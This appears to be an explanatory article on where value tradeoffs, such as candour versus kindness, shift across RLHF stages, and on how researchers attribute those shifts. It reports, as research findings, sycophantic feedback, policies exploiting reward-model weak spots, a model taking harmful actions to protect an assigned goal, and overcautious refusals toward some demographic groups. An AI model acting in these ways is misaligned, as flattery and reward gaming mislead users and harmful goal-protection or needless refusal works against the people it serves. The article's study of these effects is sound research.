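# Where value tradeoffs shift between preference data, reward model and policy

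## The training pipeline and what counts as a shift in a value tradeoff

Developers build a conversational language model in stages. They train a network to predict text, train it again to imitate good answers, and then adjust it using judgements by people or other AI models about which of two answers is better. The last step is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Any of these stages can change how the model behaves when two principles conflict. A *value tradeoff* is how much of one principle a model, or a group of people judging its answers, gives up for another when it cannot fully satisfy both. A *shift* is a change in that amount between two points in the pipeline.

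A *conflict item* is a prompt where two principles conflict, together with candidate answers that each serve one principle at the expense of the other. For example, a user might ask what the assistant thinks of a weak poem, with forced rhymes and a last stanza that repeats the first. A candid answer names both faults, while a kind one leaves them out and praises the feeling in the poem. A good critic can often be somewhat candid and somewhat kind, but if the user adds that they are sending the poem to a magazine tonight, the assistant has to sacrifice some of one for the other.

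*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested how five assistants of the time gave feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics, first with no hint of the user's opinion and then with that opinion in the prompt. The feedback moved towards the user's opinion, although the text had not changed.

### What goes in and out of each stage

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. After a poem, such a model might produce another poem or a string of forum comments. Its probabilities presumably already reflect the mix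 of flattery and criticism in the forums it was trained on.

The classic version of the later stages comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built on GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they trained the base model on example answers written by hired contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers a question instead of continuing it. If the people who write the examples open every poem review with a compliment, the model learns to do that too.

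Next, people compare answers. For 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had *annotators* rank between four and nine answers each. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The resulting *preference data* consist of prompts with two or more answers and a record of which one the annotator judged better. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen. If both answers gush about the poem, the choice between them doesn't show how the annotator weighs candour. Some teams also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but they commonly reduce it to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference for the kinder answer counts as much as a strong one.

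Annotators cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer it produces during training, so developers train a stand-in. The *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned GPT-3 by replacing its final layer with one that produces a number. The usual link between scores and judgements is the *Bradley-Terry model*, under which the chance that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

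$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, it minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer the kind answer to the poem. The loss on that pair is lowest when the kind answer scores about 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is about 0.70. A gap of 2 would correspond to 88 percent. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, stress that comparisons can identify only such differences, because adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. The score has no separate entries for candour and kindness, so the rate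 at which it trades one for the other is only implicit in which answers score higher.

In the last stage the model under training, now called the *policy*, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit, since a reward model is an imperfect copy of the annotators and a policy that drifts far enough will find its weak spots. They charge a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model, the *reference policy*, which is usually the SFT model. The objective is

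$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. Here β stands for *optimization pressure*: the larger it is, the more the reward outweighs the penalty. Most papers, and Lambert's book, put β in front of the penalty instead, so that their large β means little pressure.

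The standard algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and updates the policy in steps of limited size. InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This is possible because the objective has a closed-form solution, which lets developers replace the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference policy.

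Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check and, in several cases, a final step that merges specialist models into one. SFT and preference training are still used, but a longer recipe has more points at which a ranking of principles can change.

### Two ways to measure a tradeoff

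One way is to treat an answer's appeal as a weighted sum. Write $C$ for how candid an answer is and $K$ for how kind:

$$s(y) = w_C\, C(y) + w_K\, K(y)$$

The tradeoff is then the ratio of the weights. If $w_K$ is twice $w_C$, one unit of kindness makes up for two units of lost candour.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated weights of this kind with a cognitive model that psychologists had built to explain polite speech in people. In each test, a speaker has privately rated someone's poem, cake or presentation from one to five stars, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases (four descriptions and their negations). The researchers used many such picks to infer how much weight goes to conveying the true opinion, to making the listener feel good, and to being seen to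 strike a particular balance between the two. The third weight is included because people are often indirect. When asked to be both informative and kind about a one-star cake, they tend to call it "not amazing". The method gives an actual exchange rate between these goals, but only for situations that fit the formula. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that such models do not easily extend to open-ended conversation.

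The other measure is the share of conflict items on which one principle wins. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, wrote 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each and labelled the values behind each action. They then ranked 16 values for each model based on its choices, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 scenarios from pairs of legitimate principles. They graded each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each principle, which keeps some of the information lost by recording only which principle won.

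Counting requires no theory of how principles combine, and it works on any text a model can produce. However, the share depends on which items are in the set. Suppose the candid answer to the poem is 3 points more candid than its rival and 2 points less kind. With equal weights, the candid answer wins. If the weight on kindness rises by 40 percent, it still wins narrowly, but if the weight doubles, it loses. In a set of similar items, the share of candid wins would stay the same and then drop suddenly, even if the weight on kindness rose smoothly.

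Asking a model for its priorities cannot replace either measure. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly, both models' answers placed privacy 14th of the 16 values, but in the dilemmas privacy came first for both. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in ten newer models. Moving from an abstract questionnaire to concrete conflicts raised the relative standing of benevolence and tradition in all ten and lowered that of conformity in nine. Because these differences appeared without any retraining, a before-and-after comparison supports a claim about training only if the items and the form of the question stay the same.

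More praise is not necessarily a shift either, because the praise may be deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. Praising a strong poem is both candid and kind, so an item like that doesn't show how a model ranks candour and kindness.

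### Better answers and the same ranking, or the reverse

Overall quality can change a great deal while a tradeoff stays the same. Suppose an early version of the assistant answers the poem with "Nice, but a bit dull", and a later one singles out the best image and then explains why the last stanza adds nothing. The later answer is both more candid and more considerate. Across thousands of ordinary prompts, average ratings for both principles rise. But if the kind answer wins 70 percent of conflict items, where no answer can satisfy both principles, under both versions, the ranking of the two principles has not changed.

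The opposite case, where the tradeoff shifts but the average score rises, is easier to miss. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are conflict items, and graders who think candour should come first rate every answer out of 10. Before preference training, the candid answer wins 60 percent of the conflict items, and the average rating across all prompts is 6. After training, it wins only 30 percent, so the ranking of the two principles has flipped. The average rating falls to 4 on those 50 prompts but rises to 7 on the other 950, which brings the overall average up to 6.85.

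The published InstructGPT results show improvements in helpfulness and truthfulness, but not which takes priority when a user wants to hear something untrue. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should be based on supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

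### Where the ranking can move

There are six candidate places. The table applies each to an assistant that has become too soft on weak poems.

| Place | How it could favour kindness | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining text pairs amateur poems mostly with praise | Start from a different base model |
| SFT | The example reviews compliment and stop there | Rewrite the examples |
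| Choice of comparisons | The instructions put pleasing the user first, or few pairs include a candid answer | Relabel, or collect new pairs |
| Combination of annotators | A 55–45 split enters the data as a plain win for kindness | Pool the judgements differently |
| Reward model generalization | Warm wording scores well even on poems that annotators would have criticized | Add conflict items and retrain the reward model |
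| Policy optimization | A small lead in score turns into near-uniform praise | Lower the optimization pressure |

Instructions to annotators are the most visible of these. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They explained that they cared about the second ordering, but training for it required design decisions they left for later. The model's answers could therefore conflict with what the evaluators wanted even if every later stage worked perfectly.

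It is harder to see whether a reward model's generalization shifts a tradeoff. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72 percent of the judgements of annotators whose data they had trained on, and about 70 percent for other annotators. That is respectable, since the annotators agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. But accuracy does not show whether the errors are balanced or tend to favour kindness, and only a consistent tendency would shift the tradeoff. The places where shifts arise also overlap. Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from related language models, so a bias in the base model can enter through both the reward scores and the policy's starting point.

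The diagnosis matters because the repairs take different amounts of money and computing time, and one cannot substitute for another. Relabelling requires new preference data from people, and Lambert puts a smaller contract for such data at around $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. If the annotators favoured candour all along and the reward model failed to learn it, the developer would be paying for the same data again. Changing the base model is the most drastic option, since every later stage has to run again, and a developer without a suitable alternative must pretrain one. Pretraining DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 147,000 for the reinforcement learning that later turned it into the reasoning model R1.

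Lowering the optimization pressure is comparatively easy, since it only requires changing one number and repeating the last stage. But it also gives up part of every other improvement from the reward model, and it helps only if the softness came from that stage. Less pressure leaves the policy closer to the reference policy, so if the SFT model already flattered weak poets, the new policy will too.

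## How researchers attribute a shift to one stage

A team that suspects training has made its assistant too soft on weak poems can test the preference data, reward model and policy on the same set of items, each pairing a poem with a candid review and a kind one. The team measures how often annotators choose the kind review, how often the reward model scores it higher, and how often the policy's own reviews are kind rather than candid. A jump in this rate from one stage to the next shows roughly where the tradeoff shifted.

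The team needs to convert the three shares before comparing them. Suppose 55 percent of annotators prefer the kind review on every item. A reward model that has learned this perfectly gives the kind review a slightly higher score every time, so its share is 100 percent, which looks like a shift of 45 points. The team can correct this by turning each score difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and averaging the probabilities, which gives 55 percent again.

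The share of a shift attributed to annotators is also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who rated the same answer twice and contradicted themselves. In two of the cases, the model had merely repeated the user's message. The two ratings were 1 and 47 in one case and 1 and 91 in the other, probably because the annotator had not read the answer carefully. Researchers can roughly estimate how large a gap such noise could produce by having annotators judge some items twice.

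The policy, for its part, may not take either side. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{takes either side}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{takes either side})$$

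When the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated inbox, it ended with the harmful action in only 2.8 percent of runs. This low rate is weak evidence of caution, because the model never resolved the conflict in 84 percent of runs. Of the runs that reached a resolution, about one in six was harmful.

### Why the final policy needs two comparisons

Even when the numbers are comparable, a gap between the preference data and the final policy does not show that optimization caused it. Optimization starts from the reference policy, which may already have leaned one way. The training objective has a known solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

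$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

For a choice between one kind and one candid review, this becomes a simple sum of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{kind})}{\pi^*(\text{candid})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{kind})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{candid})} + \beta\,\big[r(\text{kind}) - r(\text{candid})\big]$$

A 55–45 split among annotators corresponds to a score difference of about 0.2. With β set to 1, optimization moves a reference policy that picks the kind review half the time to 55 percent, and one that picks it 80 percent of the time to 83 percent. Optimization adds 3 points in the second case, but someone who compared only the data with the final policy would conclude that it had amplified the annotators' preference by 28 points.

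However, a neutral reference policy would also reach 83 percent if β were about 8, and optimization would then be responsible for the shift. The data and the final policy look the same in both cases, so researchers can distinguish the two only by measuring the reference policy.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have scored the same conflict items in the preference data, the reward model, the reference policy and the final policy. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It used an AI classifier to label the stances in training datasets and in the policy's answers, but the dataset entries matched the test questions only in general topic, and it did not score the reward models in this way. Researchers therefore have to combine narrower experiments to attribute a shift to one stage.

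### What each design can prove

The easiest method is to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A researcher gives each copy the same test items and sees when the answers change. This shows when the shift happened but not what caused it, because the stage's data, its algorithm and the model it started from all contribute.

Attributing a shift to the stage where it first appears can be misleading, as an experiment on cognitive biases shows. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied several biases, including belief bias, the influence of prior beliefs on judgements about whether an argument is valid. On one measure of belief bias, which runs from −1 to 1, the pretrained-only models OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored 0.04 and −0.03. After each was fine-tuned on its own instruction dataset, they scored −0.32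 and 0.50. Timing alone would suggest that fine-tuning created the bias.

Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the datasets, so that each pretrained model was fine-tuned on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination. They measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. They attribute this to a latent tendency left by pretraining, which fine-tuning brings out and modifies. A value tradeoff could likewise change suddenly during SFT, in a direction that depends mostly on the base model.

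Because a swap like this changes one component and holds the rest fixed, it is better evidence of cause than knowing when the shift appeared. Two runs of the same recipe differ slightly by chance, so repeating the runs with different seeds helps show whether the swap changed the result by more than that.

Researchers should also check what a swap changed. In the polite-speech study, Murthy and colleagues combined two instruction-tuned models with two preference datasets and two algorithms. But every PPO run used the same ready-made reward model, so switching datasets in those runs changed the fine-tuning examples but not the reward. Swapping the base model can change the architecture, the pretraining text and, if the model is already instruction-tuned, all of the developer's earlier post-training.

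Reversing the labels tests the preference data more directly. The researcher keeps every prompt and answer and swaps only the winners and losers, as Bhatia and colleagues did with pairs of answers for and against a position. Suppose the candid answer wins 60 percent of conflict items before training, 75 percent after training on labels that favour candour, and 55 percent after training on the reversed labels. If the labels have an equally strong effect in both directions, that effect is half the difference between the two trained results, or 10 points. The midpoint of those results is 65 percent, which is 5 points above the original rate, so training also adds 5 points towards candour whichever way the labels point. Something other than the labels must cause those 5 points, perhaps the algorithm or the wording that both sets of answers share.

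This proves that labels can change the policy, but not that they do so in ordinary training, where the preferred and rejected answers may hardly differ in the values they express.

Researchers can separate the reward model's effect from that of the optimization algorithm by using *best-of-N* sampling in place of the algorithm. They draw N answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. The policy doesn't change, so any systematic difference between the selected answers and a random draw comes from the reward model. Suppose 20 percent of the reference policy's reviews are kind, the rest are candid, and the reward model always scores a kind review above a candid one. The selected review is kind unless all N draws are candid, so the share of kind reviews rises to $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 59 percent for N = 4 and 97 percent for N = 16. Researchers used best-of-N sampling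 this way in the 2023 study of sycophancy.

Best-of-N is a limited stand-in for reinforcement learning, though, because it can only choose among answers that the reference policy already gives. PPO can make an answer common even if it would not have appeared in a thousand samples from that policy, and it can spread behavior learned on one kind of prompt to another. If a tradeoff shifts under best-of-N, the reward model can cause that shift, but reinforcement learning could still shift a tradeoff that best-of-N leaves unchanged.

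Some developers combine several reward signals, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. They can retrain without one of them and see whether the shift disappears. If it does, the shift depended on that signal, at least in combination with the others. If it doesn't, the signal may still have contributed. When two signals both reward warm answers, either can be enough to produce the shift, so a researcher who removes them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed. Removing a signal also changes how strongly the remaining rewards count against the KL penalty, so the two runs differ in overall optimization pressure as well.

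Researchers can also leave out whole stages. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained a pretrained-only model on the usual Gemini SFT data and skipped the later stages. Most of the safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected a different result. It limits the claim to Gemini, and the result may change in future versions. This evidence concerns safety behaviour in general, so a particular tradeoff between two legitimate principles might still shift in a later stage.

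### The implicit reward between two checkpoints

The formula for the final policy also works backwards. Given two checkpoints $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, a researcher can work out which reward would have turned the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO relies on the same rearrangement. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that under mild conditions the rearrangement holds for any pair of models, even two from different companies. Their printed formula has β where their solution implies 1/β, but this changes only the scale of the scores.

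Suppose training raises the log-probability of a kind review from −40 to −35 and lowers that of a candid one from −42 to −45. The log-ratios are 5 and −3. With β = 1, the policy has changed as if a reward had scored the kind review 8 points higher. The researcher can compare this gap with the scores the actual reward model gave the two reviews. If it scored the kind review only 2 points higher, the other 6 points came from somewhere else, such as habits the policy picked up on other prompts.

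The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw, which is that very rare words can dominate it. A token (a word or piece of a word) whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9. One that rises from 10 to 50 percent has a log-ratio of only 1.6, although users would notice only the second change. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, $p$ and $q$:

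$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The common token now scores about 0.48 and the rare one about 0.0000035. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to favour ten words connected with authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than any alternative they tried.

Researchers also computed the implicit reward that would turn the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B into that of Llama 3.2 3B, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among some 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first, "Love" ranked second to last, and a pair of asterisks, the code for bold type, ranked last. An implicit reward covers every difference between two models, including formatting, and does not identify which part of training produced a given difference.

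### Dividing the blame between two components

After swapping two components, a team may want to report what percentage of a shift each one caused. In an invented example, a team trains two base models, L and Q, on each of two preference datasets, U and H, and counts how often the candid answer wins on the same conflict items.

| Invented results | Dataset U | Dataset H | Effect of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
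| Base model L | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Base model Q | 64% | 56% | 8 points |
| Effect of the base model | 14 points | 12 points | |

On average, changing the base model moves the result by 13 points and changing the dataset moves it by 7. The dataset effect is 2 points larger for Q than for L, a difference statisticians call an *interaction*.

The result rises by 20 points in total, from 44 percent for L with H to 64 percent for Q with U, and the base model's share of that shift depends on which change comes first. If the team changes the base model first, the result rises by 12 points to 56 percent and the dataset adds the other 8, so the base model is responsible for 60 percent of the shift. If the team changes the dataset first, the result rises by 6 points to 50 percent and the base model adds 14, or 70 percent of the shift. Averaging over both orders gives 65 percent. This average,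 known in game theory as the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the experiment makes one order more correct than the other.

With an interaction of 2 points, the choice makes little difference. It would matter if three of the four combinations were at 44 percent and only Q with U reached 64. Neither change would have any effect on its own, and the team would attribute all 20 points to whichever change it made last. A single percentage would be meaningless, and the team would do better to report that the shift requires both changes.

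Small interactions are also hard to establish. With 1,000 items in each cell and independent errors, the standard error of the 2-point interaction is about 3 points, before counting variation between training runs. Using the same items in all four cells usually helps, because some of the error cancels.

The averages also depend on which models and datasets the team compared. Datasets U and H might express similar values, in which case a small data effect would be expected. If the team had included a dataset with reversed labels, the data might have had a much larger effect than the base model. So a finding that "the base model matters more than the data" is specific to the models and data compared.

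### Changes in the test that look like changes in the model

All of these designs need the same test at every stage. In the September 2026 study of ten models by Zhang and colleagues, conformity scores differed by an average of 0.99 points on a six-point scale between the abstract questionnaire and the concrete conflicts. Telling the models that delay would lead to systemic failure and that they had to choose at once then lowered tradition by 0.54 points and raised security in all ten. If researchers gave annotators the questionnaire and tested the policy with dilemmas, they could find a shift of nearly a full point that training didn't cause.

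The answer format alone can change how often a model chooses the harmful option. Jaipersaud and Creager embedded 94 of their conflicts in short fictional scenarios and changed only how the model had to reply. When it chose between two labels, the harmful option had an average probability of 37.5 percent. When it described its next action in a sentence, 47.8 percent of its answers were harmful, and when it had to issue a command to a software tool, 73.8 percent were. These results come from a single model, but it received no training between the tests.

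Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, give reason to doubt that the gap between formats is constant. A constant gap would cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as researchers used one format throughout. Nair and Wang tested five model families before and after alignment training. In the short format, each model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it ranked highest. The value rankings from the two formats were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was modestly higher after alignment.

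Training can therefore change how a model handles a format as well as what it prioritizes, and a multiple-choice test alone cannot separate the two. The test also wasn't identical across models, because the pretrained-only models needed three worked examples in the prompt to answer the short questions properly. It is sensible to run two formats at every checkpoint, because a shift that appears in both is less likely to come from the test.

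Language is another source of variation. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared ratings on a five-point scale with open-ended answers in eight languages. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the ratings and open-ended answers agreed least in English.

Researchers usually use another language model as a judge to classify open-ended answers. Random mistakes by the judge make a shift look smaller. If it mislabels 10 percent of the answers in each category, a true shift of 20 percentage points shows up as 16. One-sided mistakes are worse because they can make a shift appear where there is none. For example, a judge might classify any review that opens with a compliment as kind. If training adds an opening compliment to every review but leaves all the criticism in place, the judge's labels will show a large shift towards kindness.

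Researchers often check the judge against people. Zhang and colleagues compared two AI judges with three human annotators and found correlations between 0.735 and 0.804 for every pair. Their main judge agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Jaipersaud and Creager report that one of them agreed with the judge on 25 of 30 inbox runs. These figures suggest that the judge is reliable on typical answers, but they would not reveal the compliment problem. To detect it, people need to check answers from before and after training separately and see whether the judge errs in the same direction on both.

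### Reading priorities from activations

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) measure a model's priorities using its *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, as well as its answers. They wrote 379 requests that put two of ten values in conflict. One asks for a glowing review of a cousin's new café that the user has not visited, which sets honesty against helpfulness. An AI judge, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each sampled answer preserved each value. The method uses the activations to try to predict the difference between the two scores, and so which value the answer will favour.

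For each pair of values, Che and Wu first find a direction in the activations that tracks this difference. They then compress the directions for all pairs into one or a few shared axes, $A$, and give each value $i$ a position on them, $\lambda_i$. For standardized activations $h$, the predicted *priority margin* between values $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^{\top} A\,h$$

A large positive margin predicts an answer that favours value $i$. Since every value has its own position, the formula gives a margin for honesty against privacy even if the fitting data included no labelled conflicts between those two.

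In five instruction-tuned models, margins for such unseen pairs had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen answer of one kind above one of the other kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Che and Wu did use labels from the pair in question, they could make a prediction from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On three pairs of values in three Qwen models, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier given only the text.

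A readout like this might show a priority changing across successive checkpoints before the change is obvious in the answers. However, Che and Wu tested only finished models. Training also changes the activations, so a readout fitted to one checkpoint could fail on the next for reasons unrelated to values. The judge's labeling mistakes also carry over to the readout. A second scoring guide left 98.6 percent of the labels unchanged, but the same judge applied both guides.

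The method is least reliable for conflicts between two protective values. When the fit included only one pair involving privacy, it put honesty and privacy in the wrong order in 88 percent of resampling runs for the largest Qwen model.

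## Which value conflicts the preference data contain

Under the weighted sum from earlier, the log-odds that an annotator prefers one review of a poem to another are

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = w_C\,\Delta C + w_K\,\Delta K$$

where ΔC and ΔK are the differences in candour and kindness. If the reviews are equally candid, ΔC is zero and the choice does not depend on the weight on candour. The annotator has to give up one principle for the other only when the two differences have opposite signs.

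A reward model learns a tradeoff between candour and kindness even if the dataset has no pairs in which the two conflict. Suppose the more candid review wins 80 percent of pairs that differ only by one unit of candour, and the kinder review wins 90 percent of pairs that differ only by one unit of kindness. The fitted weights are 1.39 for candour and 2.20 for kindness, so when one review is one unit kinder and the other is one unit more candid, the model predicts that the kinder one wins 69 percent of the time.

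Even when the data contain conflicts, they may not show how raters weigh the two values. If raters always prefer the kind review, the data show that kindness outweighs the difference in candour between those reviews, but not how much larger that difference would have to be to change the result. If raters usually prefer the candid review, but it is always longer because naming faults takes space, the data cannot separate a preference for candour from a preference for length. A reward model that learns the preference for length will give high scores to padded, flattering reviews.

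### Why average values hide the tradeoff

The simplest audit counts the values that appear in a dataset. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted values into seven categories drawn from papers on philosophy, ethics and technology. Five researchers labelled 6,501 entries from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On 200 entries that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

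Obi and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on these labels. It was about 80 percent accurate, and human checkers judged 84 percent of 500 sampled classifications correct. The researchers ran it on all of HH-RLHF, on OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, and on Alpaca GPT-4, which pairs instructions with answers.

| Share of entries | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
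|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The preferred and rejected columns for HH-RLHF are almost identical, but the method could hardly have found a large gap, so this is weak evidence that annotators' choices had nothing to do with values. Each label covers a whole conversation, including the user's messages, and the two versions in a pair differ only in the final reply. One example of "duty and accountability" opens with a user who wants to rob their dentist, and a different reply would probably have left the label unchanged. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, so in long conversations it may never have reached the final reply. For the other two datasets, Obi and colleagues classified only one answer per question, so those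 figures describe the answers' content, not annotators' preferences. Bhatia and colleagues later widened the value gap between preferred and rejected replies on purpose to see whether training would then move a model further.

Even perfect labels could hide the tradeoff between candour and kindness. Imagine two datasets, A and B, each with 10,000 pairs of poem reviews. In 4,950 pairs the reviews differ only in candour, and in another 4,950 only in kindness. Annotators prefer the more candid or kinder review 80 percent of the time in each group. The last 100 pairs each contain a candid but harsh review and a kind but evasive one. Annotators choose the candid review in 80 of these pairs in dataset A and in 20 of them in dataset B.

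Across all pairs that differ in candour, the candid review wins 80.0 percent of the time in A and 78.8 percent in B. An auditor who looked only at these averages would see little difference between the datasets, although their annotators ranked the principles in opposite orders. A reward model could miss the difference too. If it uses the weighted sum, the 9,900 ordinary pairs dominate the fit, and it predicts that candour wins 52 percent of conflicts after training on A and 48 percent after training on B. A more flexible model could do better, but it would have only 100 examples from which to learn that conflicts follow a different rule from ordinary pairs. The win rate within the mixed pairs is therefore the useful statistic for an audit. It also matters for how far policy optimization later amplifies a preference.

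### What HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback set out to measure

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built HH-RLHF to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but they collected the two kinds of judgement separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (*red-teaming*) and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the rejected one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

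The principles conflict in this data. A model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance at predicting the other, presumably because the more harmful answer is often the one that does what the user asked. However, the instructions favoured helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other, so no worker had to decide how much risk a given amount of help justifies.

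The relative size of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the data can affect the tradeoff. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, a split of 73 to 27. If the same borderline pair appeared in both parts in that proportion, with opposite winners, a reward model would learn to score the helpful answer about 1.0 higher only because Anthropic had collected more helpfulness data. However, Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were much less sensitive to the proportions, perhaps because they could predict from the conversation which standard applied.

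The subject of a conversation often shows whether it comes from the helpful or the harmless part of the data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) found only one topic in both parts, generic talk between a person and an assistant. The helpful part covers subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, and the harmless part covers digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" are also more frequent in the harmless part. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the data, and the models became overcautious to different degrees for different demographic groups. A model can thus learn to be careful around a subject without learning to weigh harm against help.

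They also read 4,200 of the answers that had won as less harmful. Only 11.8 percent refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse. So the data often reward incompetence along with harmlessness and contain few examples of a good refusal winning.

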